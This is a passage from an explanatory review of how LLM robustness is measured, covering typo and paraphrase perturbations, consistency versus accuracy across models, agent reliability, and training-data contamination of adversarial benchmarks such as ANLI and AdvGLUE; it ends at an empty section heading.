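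The choice of label names can affect scores more than the perturbation does. In part-of-speech tagging, a model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Given one example, GPT-3.5 scored 71.5% when the prompt spelled out the labels in words and 88.4% when it used the dataset's own abbreviations. Swapping prefixes in the test sentences lowered either score by less than half a point.

The effect of the examples is harder to classify in one restaurant-review test that adds opinions about other aspects of the meal. GPT-3.5 fell from 89.5% to 55.3% without examples, but only from 92.6% to 89.5% with three. Without examples, it may have answered in the right format but judged the whole review instead of the one aspect. The 55.3% is an average over three prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, so some prompts made the task much clearer than others.

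In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the experiment to six OpenAI models. They found the models about equally robust on every task except judging one aspect of a review. For davinci, the original GPT-3, removing the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt made most replies unusable on most of the datasets they tried.

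Even there, the prompt could matter more than the model. When the transformation reversed opinions about other aspects of a laptop, text-davinci-003 scored 55.6% with three examples and the newer gpt-3.5-turbo scored 47.9%, but text-davinci-003's score had a standard deviation of 11 points across prompts. The two papers share several authors and the text-davinci-003 results, so these scores are not an independent check on Chen and colleagues' findings.

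### Typos on seven model configurations

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more capable models of 2026 can read through ordinary typing errors. They used their own software, which makes edits much like TextFlint's. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, a letter swap exchanges two neighbouring letters, and filler insertion adds phrases such as "um" or "you know". In the main experiment, keyboard noise and letter swaps each changed one character in 10% of the words.

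The seed data came from GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (which of two ways of doing an everyday task makes physical sense) and HellaSwag (the most likely continuation of a text). The team tested four open instruction-tuned models on 1,000 items from each dataset, with three random seeds. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, on only 100 items each. They tested GPT-5.4 once with reasoning off and once with it set to high.

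Each cell after the clean average gives the points lost to keyboard noise, followed by the points lost to letter swaps.

| Model | Clean average | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 6.6 / 4.9 | 17.0 / 19.8 | 18.6 / 22.4 | 7.5 / 21.8 | 12.4 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 11.1 / 8.2 | 17.2 / 12.8 | 12.0 / 13.9 | 18.0 / 27.8 | 14.6 / 15.7 |
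| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 11.6 / 8.9 | 14.4 / 15.2 | 6.6 / 7.7 | 12.1 / 19.6 | 11.2 / 12.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 7.5 / 6.6 | 16.7 / 17.1 | 17.0 / 15.5 | 13.9 / 27.6 | 13.7 / 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 8 / 5 | 14 / 0 | 6 / 1 | 4 / 18 | 8.0 / 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 11 / 1 | 16 / 7 | 6 / −3 | 4 / 15 | 9.3 / 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 19 / 3 | 8 / 1 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 23 | 14.7 / 8.7 |

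Typos still lower every model's accuracy. Mistral has the smallest average drop of the four open models, but also the lowest accuracy with and without typos. Filler insertion has almost no effect, lowering the open models' accuracy by less than 2 points on any dataset.

Reasoning didn't reduce the average loss. It cut GPT-5.4's loss to keyboard noise on PIQA from 16 points to 8, but increased it on the other three datasets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, which is a stronger claim than 400 items can support. With keyboard noise, GPT-5.4 got 326 items right without reasoning and 303 with it. That gap of 23 items is about two standard errors by the unpaired formula, and HellaSwag accounts for 14 of them. With letter swaps, it got 343 right without reasoning and 327 with it, a gap that chance could easily explain. Unreadable answers probably didn't cause these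 gaps, since GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on clean text with and without reasoning.

Asking GPT-4o to work step by step in its visible answer gave a similar result. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 42% to 90% on the clean problems and from 40% to 70% on the problems with letter swaps. The performance drop grew from 2 points to 20, so a tester who looked only at the drop would choose the prompt with lower accuracy on both versions.

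### Typos that change the problem

In GSM8K, a letter swap can change a number, turning "48 eggs" into "84 eggs", a problem the other three datasets mostly avoid. A model that correctly solves the altered problem will then get a different answer from the one in the key, and it cannot recover the original number by reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which an open model had solved the clean problem and was then given a version with letter swaps. The model got the altered problem wrong 77% of the time when the swaps changed a number and 33% of the time when they didn't. They acknowledge that a corrupted number is still a valid number and that nobody can correct it from the altered text alone, but they still treat these failures as a weakness of the models. Some of these failures are better described as wrong labels. Letter swaps in ordinary words also seem to do real harm,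 given the 33% error rate.

The loss in accuracy also varies greatly between their experiments. In the main experiment, letter swaps cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a second experiment, with 500 items and the same nominal rate of typos, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%. Sampling error can't explain the 26-point difference between the two scores on altered text, so the prompts or the software probably differed as well. This makes drops hard to compare even within one team's work.

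### Why typos hurt more than fillers

A typo usually breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, whereas "um" only adds another familiar word. Models use attention to weigh different parts of their input, and Zhu and colleagues found that the unusual tokens draw it away from the words that matter.

They then tried to restore the lost accuracy by changing the internal processing of the four open models. Using the attention pattern from the clean text but keeping the unusual tokens reduced accuracy further in all four, significantly in three. Restoring both the attention pattern and the original tokens recovered 45 to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. This may explain why reasoning doesn't help much, since the model processes the question incorrectly before it starts to reason.

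Correcting the text first is also risky. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the noisy prompts before answering them, its BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because it altered passages that the questions depended on. The stronger Llama 3.3 70B did better as the rewriter, recovering all the accuracy lost to keyboard noise on BoolQ, but none of the accuracy lost to letter swaps or on GSM8K.

### Can new seed data keep a library useful?

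New seed data can't help when the transformation has become easy. If every model scores about the same on the altered items as on the originals, the library adds nothing to an ordinary test on the same data.

Filler insertion has reached that point for the models Zhu and colleagues tested. They inserted filler into four datasets at four rates, up to 30% of the words, and none of the four open models lost as much as 5 points on any dataset. Scanning errors may be nearing that point for larger models. These errors lowered TextFlint's grammar ratings more than most edits did, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 89% on BoolQ with them and 88% without. On GSM8K, it scored 95% on clean text, 91% with scanning errors in 10% of the words, and 93% with errors in 20%. With 100 items per test, none of these differences is significant.

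Harder seed data can lower scores without making the perturbation any harder. Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% of clean GSM8K problems and 68% of clean algebra problems from the harder MATH dataset. Letter swaps lowered its score by 13 points on GSM8K and 8 points on the algebra problems. This left it at 60% on the algebra problems, but most of the shortfall from 100% came from the difficulty of the algebra, not the letter swaps.

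A change of language seems to be an exception. On CMath, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, keyboard noise cut the same model's accuracy from 94% to 64%, compared with a loss of about 1 point on GSM8K. But Zhu and colleagues had to change the transformation as well as the data. Their Chinese version replaces a character with one that has a nearby Unicode number, a mistake that someone typing Chinese by pronunciation would not normally make. The drop may therefore show only that an arbitrary wrong character makes text harder to understand than a wrong letter does.

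A tester can make an easy transformation harder by applying it more heavily. This worked for keyboard noise on two of the open models. On clean GSM8K problems, Qwen3.5 9B led Gemma 2 9B by 84.5% to 80.4%. With keyboard noise in 20% of the words, Gemma led by 57.5% to 46.1%, a gap of about five standard errors. But with letter swaps at the same rate, the two models scored about 1 point apart, so the result depends on the type of typo as well as the amount.

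Heavier noise eventually makes a test too hard to be useful. With keyboard noise in 30% of the words, the open models scored 52 to 63% on BoolQ, where guessing gives about 50%. Zhu and colleagues say that people can easily read text with small typos, but they didn't test people on the altered items. Without a human score, it is hard to tell at what point the noise removes so much information that the test no longer measures robustness.

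Ordinary typos are still difficult for frontier models, since GPT-5.4 lost 5 to 15 points on average. However, 400 items were too few to separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.4 without reasoning under keyboard noise. GPT-4o averaged 79.8% and GPT-5.4 averaged 81.5%, a gap well within the error. An unpaired comparison would need nearly 4,000 items to confirm a gap of that size. A library can easily alter that many items, provided the tester has enough different originals and keeps typos out of the numbers in them.

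## Whether consistency separates models whose accuracy does not

On text with keyboard noise, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 got almost the same share of items right. One may still have changed its answers more often than the other, which would lower its consistency, the share of items on which a model gives the same answer to every version of the item. If consistency still separated models after accuracy had saturated, testers could get more use out of old, easy datasets. However, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reports that consistency rises so closely with accuracy that measuring it separately may add little.

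### Nine models and 24 versions of every item

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open models, from gpt-oss-20b and phi-4 up to the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3. They used 100 items from each of six datasets: IMDB's film reviews, BoolQ's yes/no questions, the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro, GPQA's graduate-level science questions, and RewardBench, which tests how well models judge chatbots' replies.

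Each item came in 24 versions, which combined four settings:

| Setting | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Wording of the instruction | Original or paraphrase |
| Worked examples | Two or four |
| Noise | None, another character (such as a tab) in place of each space, or a random string at both ends |
| Temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) | 0.2 or 0.6 |

These edits are much milder than AdvGLUE's or TextFlint's, since none of them rewords the review or question itself.

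An item counts as consistent only if all 24 answers match, so a single deviation is enough to fail it.

Nine models tested on six datasets give 54 pairs of accuracy and consistency scores. A straight line fitted to them has a slope of 1.05, and accuracy explains 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model becomes robust on a task by mastering it. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring and improving robustness separately, and that models are already reliable enough to use on older, easier tasks.

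### Easy and hard datasets produce most of the correlation

The nine models averaged 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA. Differences between datasets make up about 87% of the variation in accuracy across the 54 pairs, and differences between models on the same dataset make up the rest. The correlation therefore mostly shows that models are steadier on easy tasks than on hard ones. It provides little evidence about whether the more accurate of two models on the same easy task is also steadier.

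Accuracy leaves 7.6% of the variance in consistency unexplained. Given the slope and the spread of the accuracy scores, that is a standard deviation of nearly 6 points of consistency. The models' accuracy on IMDB varied by only 2 points, so models with the same accuracy could still differ in consistency.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that a model's characteristics matter less than its competence at the task. Their choice of models may partly explain this conclusion, because the nine models are fairly close in strength while the datasets differ greatly. A wider range of models would probably have made those characteristics look more important.

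They also looked for the same pattern in ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, which rates a model as more robust the less its result on each item varies. On its WikiTableQuestions dataset, more accurate models were mostly more robust, but Qwen2 72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with nearly equal scores of 0.86 and 0.85, had robustness scores of 0.75 and 0.61. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness score, presumably because it failed nearly every question however it was presented.

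### How much consistency chance would produce

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared each consistency score with a chance baseline. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each of an item's 24 versions correctly, independently of the others, its chance of answering all 24 correctly is 0.97²⁴, or 48%. That chance falls to 29% at 95% accuracy and to below 1% at 80%.

The table compares this baseline with the measured scores. The IMDB baseline is the paper's own, calculated from unrounded accuracy.

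| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Chance baseline | Measured consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB, all nine models | 95–97% | 33–54% | 81–94% |
| BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b | about 94% | 20–25% | 78% |
| BoolQ, gpt-oss-20b | about 94% | 20–25% | 56% |
| BoolQ, Llama 4 Scout | 88% | about 5% | about 75% |

(The paper reports that Llama 4 Scout beat its baseline by 70.4 points, which implies a consistency of about 75%.)

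Every model did much better than chance, but the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on every item, and some reviews are harder than others. A model that always misjudged the same three reviews out of 100 and got the other 97 right would be 97% accurate and 100% consistent. Beating the baseline shows that a model's mistakes cluster on particular items, which would be true of almost any model.

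The models were also fairly inconsistent on IMDB, an easy task. Even the most consistent model changed its answer at least once on 6 of the 100 reviews, and the least consistent did so on 19. Someone who needs the same review to get the same label every time couldn't learn this from accuracies of 95 to 97%.

### Two models with the same accuracy on BoolQ

The best evidence that consistency can separate models comes from the two gpt-oss models on BoolQ. Their accuracy differed by one point, which is well within the error on 100 items, but their consistency differed by 22 points.

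With 100 items, that 22-point gap has a standard error of 6.5 points, so it is 3.4 standard errors wide. The two models answered the same questions, but the paper doesn't report how much their unsteady items overlap. In the worst case, 44 items would favour the larger model and 22 the smaller one, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues picked this pair as an example after seeing the results, though, and nine models make 36 possible pairs. The probability of a gap of at least 3.4 standard errors arising by chance is about one in 1,500 for a single pair and at most about one in 40 for any of 36, so the difference is probably real. On MMLU, the larger model was again much more consistent (the paper reports a 40% difference), but it was also 6 points more accurate.

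Llama 4 Scout was 6 points less accurate than gpt-oss-20b on BoolQ but about 19 points more consistent, a difference of nearly three standard errors.

The evidence from IMDB is weaker. The gap between the most and least consistent models was 13 points, but sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points among nine equally consistent models. Item-level results might still reveal a difference.

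An old, easy dataset can therefore still separate some models by consistency, but 100 items are enough to detect only large gaps. If two models are each about 80% consistent, an unpaired comparison needs about 500 items to establish a 5-point difference. With 24 versions of each item, each model must give 12,000 replies.

### Why rare slips matter so much

A very small difference in error rate can produce a large gap in consistency. A model that can answer every question but errs at random on 1% of its replies would answer all 24 versions correctly on 79% of the items. If it erred on 2.4% of its replies, that would fall to 56%. These figures are close to the gpt-oss models' scores on BoolQ, but the difference in accuracy in this example is only 1.4 points.

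This sensitivity makes the measure useful when accuracy has levelled off, but it also makes consistency scores depend on the number of versions. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of its replies would be 94% consistent over six versions, compared with 79% over 24. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found this effect when they tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The number of questions that the models answered consistently fell with each paraphrase added, up to five per question.

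The cause of the slips on BoolQ is unclear. Some of gpt-oss-20b's inconsistency may have nothing to do with changes to the text, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report no control in which a model received an identical prompt 24 times. Formatting may also contribute, because the scoring program ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces but otherwise requires an exact match. It would count "Yes, it is" as wrong and as different from "yes".

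A tester could separate these causes by running the unaltered prompt as many times as there are versions of it. Only the extra inconsistency on the altered prompts would then be evidence of fragility.

### Paraphrases with the randomness turned off

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran a similar test with the randomness in the models' word choice turned off. They reworded the questions themselves, used software to check that each paraphrase kept the meaning, and had 13 models, including four closed ones from OpenAI, write free-form answers.

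The table shows six models with nearly equal accuracy on 989 GSM8K problems. The last column gives the share of problems on which a model's result changed with the wording, so lower means more consistent.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Problems with mixed results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.9 | 89.6 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.6 | 89.0 | 17.2 |
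| Qwen3 32B | 94.2 | 88.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 89.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2 | 87.0 | 20.8 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 8B differ by less than a point in accuracy on the original wording, which could easily be luck. Their shares of mixed results differ by 5.7 points, or 3.3 standard errors. The result resembles the one on BoolQ, but with about ten times as many items and without the randomness. Average accuracy over all the wordings shows the same difference less clearly.

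The other five models are within about 2 points of each other in the last column, and each gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points. So we can't rank them by consistency any better than by accuracy.

Faulty paraphrases may be one reason. Human annotators agreed that the paraphrase meant exactly the same as the original in 92 to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. If 2% of paraphrases change the problem and each problem has five of them, nearly 10% of problems will have at least one faulty paraphrase. Even a perfect model would then give mixed results on most of those problems. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged, but inconsistency caused by faulty paraphrases would affect the best models most.

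Their results also weaken the idea that accuracy determines consistency. GPT-4.1 was about 94% accurate on both GSM8K and a sample of about 150 problems from the harder MATH-500, but its results were mixed on 15.1% of the GSM8K problems and only 7.7% of the MATH-500 problems. More paraphrases may have passed the checks for one dataset than for the other, which could explain some of the difference.

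Faghih and colleagues agree with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues on the broader trend. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were both more accurate and more consistent. Longer reasoning improved both measures on average, although many answers still changed with the wording. Zhu and colleagues found no such benefit for GPT-5.4 with typos, which can destroy information that a paraphrase keeps.

### Models that are consistently wrong

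A model that can't do the task can also score high on consistency. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 0.9% of the questions correctly but had mixed results on just 4.2%. It was consistent because it declined to answer about 95% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly and had mixed results on 29.7%.

Lunardi and colleagues found the same split among their 34 models. Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of +0.79 in models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 in smaller ones. Four of the weakest models, from three developers, had identical accuracy to two decimal places on all six benchmarks, probably because each always picked the same option. Even among the larger models, accuracy explains only about 62% of the variance in consistency, compared with the 92.4% that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report.

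Strong models can be consistently wrong too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and company reports, varied in ten ways, such as by paraphrasing, translating or reordering the options. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

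That 60% partly reflects how consistent the models were overall, since about 90% of all cases met the threshold. Only 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the inconsistent ones. Consistency is therefore a useful clue to correctness, but ranking models by consistency alone would give them credit for repeating their mistakes. Faghih and colleagues also report the share of items that a model gets right in every version, a measure that avoids this problem.

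One advantage of consistency over accuracy on old datasets is that it doesn't use the answer key, so wrong labels don't lower it. The share of items a model gets right in every version does use the answer key, so a tester would do best to report it alongside plain consistency.

### Agents and deliberately misleading inputs

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only classification tasks, left out closed models because of the cost, and used no strong adversarial attacks. Their random strings and replaced spaces are the same for every model, whereas AdvGLUE's attack programs searched for edits that would fool a particular model.

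Results for agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, fit less neatly with the claim that robustness follows from mastery. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases, and that models still differed considerably in how well they handled reworded instructions. On GAIA, robustness had no systematic relationship with task difficulty.

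Different measures probably explain part of the disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues divide a model's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, so gains on some tasks can offset losses on others, which strict consistency does not allow. They measured steadiness separately by running every unchanged task five times, and found that agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. This happened even with the temperature set to zero wherever a model allowed it, so repeated runs are a necessary control even without deliberate randomness. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports more favourable results, with newer models solving the tasks within their reach more reliably across repeated attempts on every benchmark except a medical one.

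High accuracy on normal inputs seems to offer less protection when the changed input is misleading. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) compared agents' success on the same tasks with normal and misleading charts. Success with normal charts had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the share of solved tasks that agents could still solve when the charts were misleading, and even the best agents failed about 40% of the tasks they had solved before. Charts are very different from film reviews, and a misleading chart is a harsher test than a reworded instruction, but the distractor sentences in Adversarial SQuAD mislead models in a similar way.

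There seem to be no strict consistency results for ANLI or AdvGLUE. ANLI would suit the measure because a tester can present one item in several ways without needing an unaltered original. Items with disputed labels would need separate treatment, since a model that switches between two defensible labels isn't necessarily fragile.

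## Whether models have already seen the published adversarial sets

A model's score on ANLI or AdvGLUE can rise because the model reads better or because its training data contained the test items. If one developer's data included the answers and another's didn't, the gap between their models' scores partly reflects this contamination.

### Four kinds of exposure

Training data can contain part of a test without containing the answers. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) distinguish exposure to a test's raw text from exposure to its labels, and exposure to the test items from exposure to the training items published with them. Models can also have practised on the same task format. The table applies these distinctions to ANLI.

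| What the training data contain | Example | Likely effect on the ANLI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source passages without labels | The Wikipedia article behind a passage | Small |
| Test items with labels | A copy of the test file on a code-sharing site | Possibly very large |
| The training split | Other hypotheses from the same three rounds, with labels | Depends on how much the model can learn from them |
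| Practice on the same format | Another inference dataset with the same three labels | Fewer misunderstandings of the task |

Only the labelled test items reveal the answers, and such items do get into training data. Sainz and colleagues cite a finding that C4, a widely used web corpus, contained the test splits of several benchmarks, which the crawler had collected from GitHub. They consider a result completely invalid if the model has trained on the labelled test split. If the model has trained only on the training split, they accept comparisons with other models trained on that split, but not a claim that the model solved the task without training for it.

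### Adversarial sets in instruction-tuning data

At least one language model is known to have been trained on examples from the training splits of ANLI and PAWS. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 public datasets as instructions and trained a 137-billion-parameter Google model on them, using at most 30,000 examples from each. They called the resulting model FLAN. The datasets included ANLI, PAWS and all five of the GLUE tasks that AdvGLUE alters. HANS isn't among the inference sets in their results.

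Wei and colleagues wanted to measure performance on unfamiliar tasks, so they trained several versions of FLAN, each without the type of task they would test it on. The versions they tested on ANLI and PAWS were trained on no inference or paraphrase data during instruction tuning, but a version meant for a translation test was trained on both ANLI and PAWS. Later instruction-tuning collections differ in what they hold out.

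| Collection | ANLI | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN (2021) | In the mixture, but held out for inference and paraphrase tests | Same as ANLI |
| T0 (2021) | Held out with all other inference data | Not covered by the ban on inference data |
| Flan 2022 | In the mixture, through FLAN | In the mixture, through FLAN |

The T0 row comes from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) merged the original FLAN data with the collection behind T0 and several others to make Flan 2022, which has more than 1,800 tasks. It describes four inference validation sets as "held-in", meaning the model had trained on those tasks. An ANLI score for Flan-T5, a public model trained on this collection, therefore doesn't mean the same as one for T0, even if neither model has seen any test items.

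The training split seems to matter far more on PAWS than on ANLI. Wei and colleagues report that an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on PAWS scored 91.9%, while the much larger FLAN scored 61.5% without paraphrase training, where guessing gives 50%. On ANLI's third round, a BERT model fine-tuned on ANLI scored 43.5%, and FLAN scored 47.0% without training on any inference data. BERT is far smaller than FLAN, so the ANLI scores don't show that a large model would learn little from ANLI's training split.

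Instruction tuning on other tasks can also raise scores. The model behind FLAN scored 39.3% on the third round before instruction tuning and nearly 8 points higher afterward, although the added data contained no inference items. The prompts also changed, which may account for some of the gain. Such a gain isn't cheating, but it can produce different scores for two models that are equally good at inference.

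Instruction tuning could also reintroduce an old weakness by training models to rely somewhat on word overlap. FLAN's mixture includes MNLI and QQP, the datasets from which BERT learned to do this, although the mixture also includes ANLI and PAWS examples, which train models not to.

### The overlap test and estimated performance gain

Developers with access to the pre-training data can search it for test items. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of doing this. A common method is to check each test item for 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive tokens) that also occur in the training data. The item's contamination score is the share of its tokens that lie in these 8-grams. If ten consecutive tokens in a 40-token item match the training data, and nothing else does, the item scores 25%. The tester sets a threshold, flags every item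 that scores above it and treats the rest as clean.

The estimated performance gain is the model's accuracy on all items minus its accuracy on the clean ones. Suppose a program flags 300 of 1,200 items as contaminated, and the model gets 76% of the flagged items right (228) and 68% of the clean ones (612). Its overall accuracy is 840 of 1,200, or 70%, so the estimated gain is 70 − 68 = 2 points. This equals the flagged share times the gap between the two groups, 0.25 × 8, so even a large gap hardly affects the total score when few items are flagged.

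Singh and colleagues test whether a gain is more than noise by dividing it by the standard error of accuracy on a sample the size of the clean set. That error is about 1.5 points here, so the gain would not count as significant. But this test is conservative when most items are clean. Comparing the two groups directly gives a gap of 8 points with a standard error of 2.9, which would rarely happen by chance.

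Even a significant gap doesn't prove memorization. An item about a famous event is more likely to share phrases with web text and may also be easier. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows only a correlation.

Singh and colleagues estimated how much seeing test data in training raised scores, using 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points on the programming problems in HumanEval. It was at least 10 points on HellaSwag, which, like the adversarial sets, contains items selected to be hard for models. These estimates may be too high, because the researchers chose the contamination threshold that gave the most significant gain for each model and benchmark.

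Overlap between a test and a model's training data doesn't always raise scores. On two common-sense tests, Singh and colleagues found overlap in up to about half of the items but no significant gain for any model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports virtually no effect on Natural Questions, although it estimates that 52% of items were contaminated. One reason may be that seeing a question helps a model much less than seeing the question with its answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) finds that contamination with both the question and the answer can severely affect results, but contamination in general doesn't improve scores uniformly.

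Larger models seem to benefit more from test items that appeared in their training data. Contamination can therefore widen the score gap between a small model and a large one trained on the same data, and make a test look better at separating models than it is.

### ANLI has almost no clean items

The method fails when the program flags nearly every item. If only 30 of the 1,200 items are clean and the model gets about 68% of them right, its score on them has a standard error of about 8.5 points, and a single item changes that score by 3.3 points. The tester could learn almost nothing from an estimated gain of 2 points, or even 10.

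Wei and colleagues checked whether FLAN had seen test items during pre-training. They flagged any item that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the pre-training data, then compared FLAN's accuracy on all items with its accuracy on the unflagged ones.

| ANLI round | Items | Clean items | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, clean | Estimated gain | Standard error of clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
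| 1 | 1,000 | 14 | 48.1 | 57.1 | −9.0 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 21 | 42.9 | 38.1 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 718 | 44.2 | 45.3 | −1.1 | 1.9 |

The gains in the first two rounds have opposite signs, and both are smaller than the error. Only the third round has enough clean items for a useful estimate, and it shows no evidence of inflation.

Wei and colleagues also found that about 97 to 98% of the overlaps in the first two rounds were in the passages, not the hypotheses. They think the overlap is unlikely to have affected FLAN's scores, because the passages come from Wikipedia and seeing one doesn't reveal whether a newly written hypothesis follows from it. This seems right for most items, although a model trained on the whole article may have learned a fact that the passage leaves out.

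Madaan and colleagues ran the 8-gram test for the two models they trained from scratch. Nearly every item in ANLI's third round shared at least one 8-gram with the training data. When they counted any overlap as contamination, the estimated gain from contamination rose sharply, but it varied erratically as they raised the threshold and more items counted as clean. They attribute the jump to the small number of clean items. At other thresholds, they found almost no inflation for either model. Large parts of MNLI and SNLI also overlapped with the training data, probably because their premises came from public sources, but the overlap again had no effect on the scores.

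They found almost no overlap on HANS, but many HANS sentences are too short to contain eight tokens. A match for "The plumber thanked the tailor" would have to continue into the second sentence, so the program could miss a copy that had a label or other text between the two sentences. It would also miss thousands of sentences made from the same templates with different nouns.

### Conflicting figures for the same set

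Estimates of ANLI's overlap with training data differ widely. Wei and colleagues flagged 40% of the third round, while Madaan and colleagues found some overlap in nearly all of it. Wei and colleagues also found far more overlap in the first two rounds than GPT-3's developers had, and suggest this is because their own corpus contained a more recent copy of Wikipedia. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) use ANLI's test sets to represent unfamiliar data in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, but also mention the risk of contamination.

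These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, since each team searched a different corpus and the length of text that counted as a match varied. A contamination rate depends on the corpus and the matching rule as well as the test, so no single figure can apply to ANLI.

The best rule for detecting overlap is also uncertain. Singh and colleagues found that requiring matching runs longer than eight tokens missed overlap that affected scores, which counts against the 13-word rule used for FLAN. They also found that counting only the longest match in each item usually worked better than adding up all matches. On GSM8K, MATH and a set of programming problems, only the longest-match rule detected a significant gain. Madaan and colleagues added up all matching tokens, so their analysis could have missed an effect that the longest-match rule would reveal. That rule would also stop several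 short, common phrases from adding up to a high overlap score, which might leave ANLI with more clean items at a given threshold.

ANLI isn't the only test with this problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that on some benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, 8-gram overlap with the training data was too high to give a good estimate of the gain from contamination, even with higher thresholds.

### Closed and instruction-tuned models

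Madaan and colleagues' result doesn't rule out contamination in other models. They trained the two models they checked on their own mix of data, and didn't examine the training data of the six Llama and Mistral models whose accuracy they report. The smaller of the two stayed at chance on HANS, so it had no inflated score to detect. Larger models can benefit more from contaminated items, and the largest model they checked had 70 billion parameters, while the best model in their accuracy tests had 405 billion.

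Both were also base models, and a developer can add ANLI's training split later, during instruction tuning, even if a search of the pre-training data found nothing. Sainz and colleagues describe how models can also be exposed after release, when companies retrain their systems on what users type. Researchers who paste test items into a chat service may add to this exposure.

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data. Sainz and colleagues suggest giving the model a few examples from a dataset, asking it to continue, and checking whether it reproduces the next ones. They report that ChatGPT generated parts of several datasets, including CoNLL-2003, the named-entity set that the TextFlint tests of GPT-3.5 used as seed data. But a model may have trained on a dataset even if it can't reproduce it.

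Low scores limit how much contamination can explain. A model that had memorised ANLI's labels would score close to 100%, and none of the six base models exceeded 70% on the third round. Contamination would normally raise a score, so if those models had seen some of the answers, ANLI is even harder for them than their scores suggest. This argument cannot rule out memorisation when a newer model scores 95%.

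### AdvGLUE's public and hidden items

AdvGLUE has public labels for its development set but not for its test set. If a model did much better on the development set, memorised labels would be a likely reason. ANLI doesn't allow this comparison, because its test labels are also public.

The published results allow a rough check for early 2023. ChatGPT averaged 69.8% on the development set, counting MNLI twice to match the hidden set's average, and GPT-3.5 averaged 67.4% on the hidden set. The 2.4-point gap has a standard error of about 2, so it gives no clear sign of memorisation. The two tests used different prompts and probably different versions of the model, which could have hidden a small effect. The development set has now been public for several more years, and a similar check on a current frontier model would need the builders' help.

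Private labels only partly protect AdvGLUE from contamination. Most of its items are altered versions of GLUE items that have been online, with the same labels, since 2018. A model that memorised an original item and its label may therefore recognise the altered version and answer it correctly. If the model doesn't recognise the altered version, memorisation raises only its clean accuracy. This exaggerates the performance drop, so a contaminated model may seem more fragile than a clean one.

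### Reworded copies in the training data

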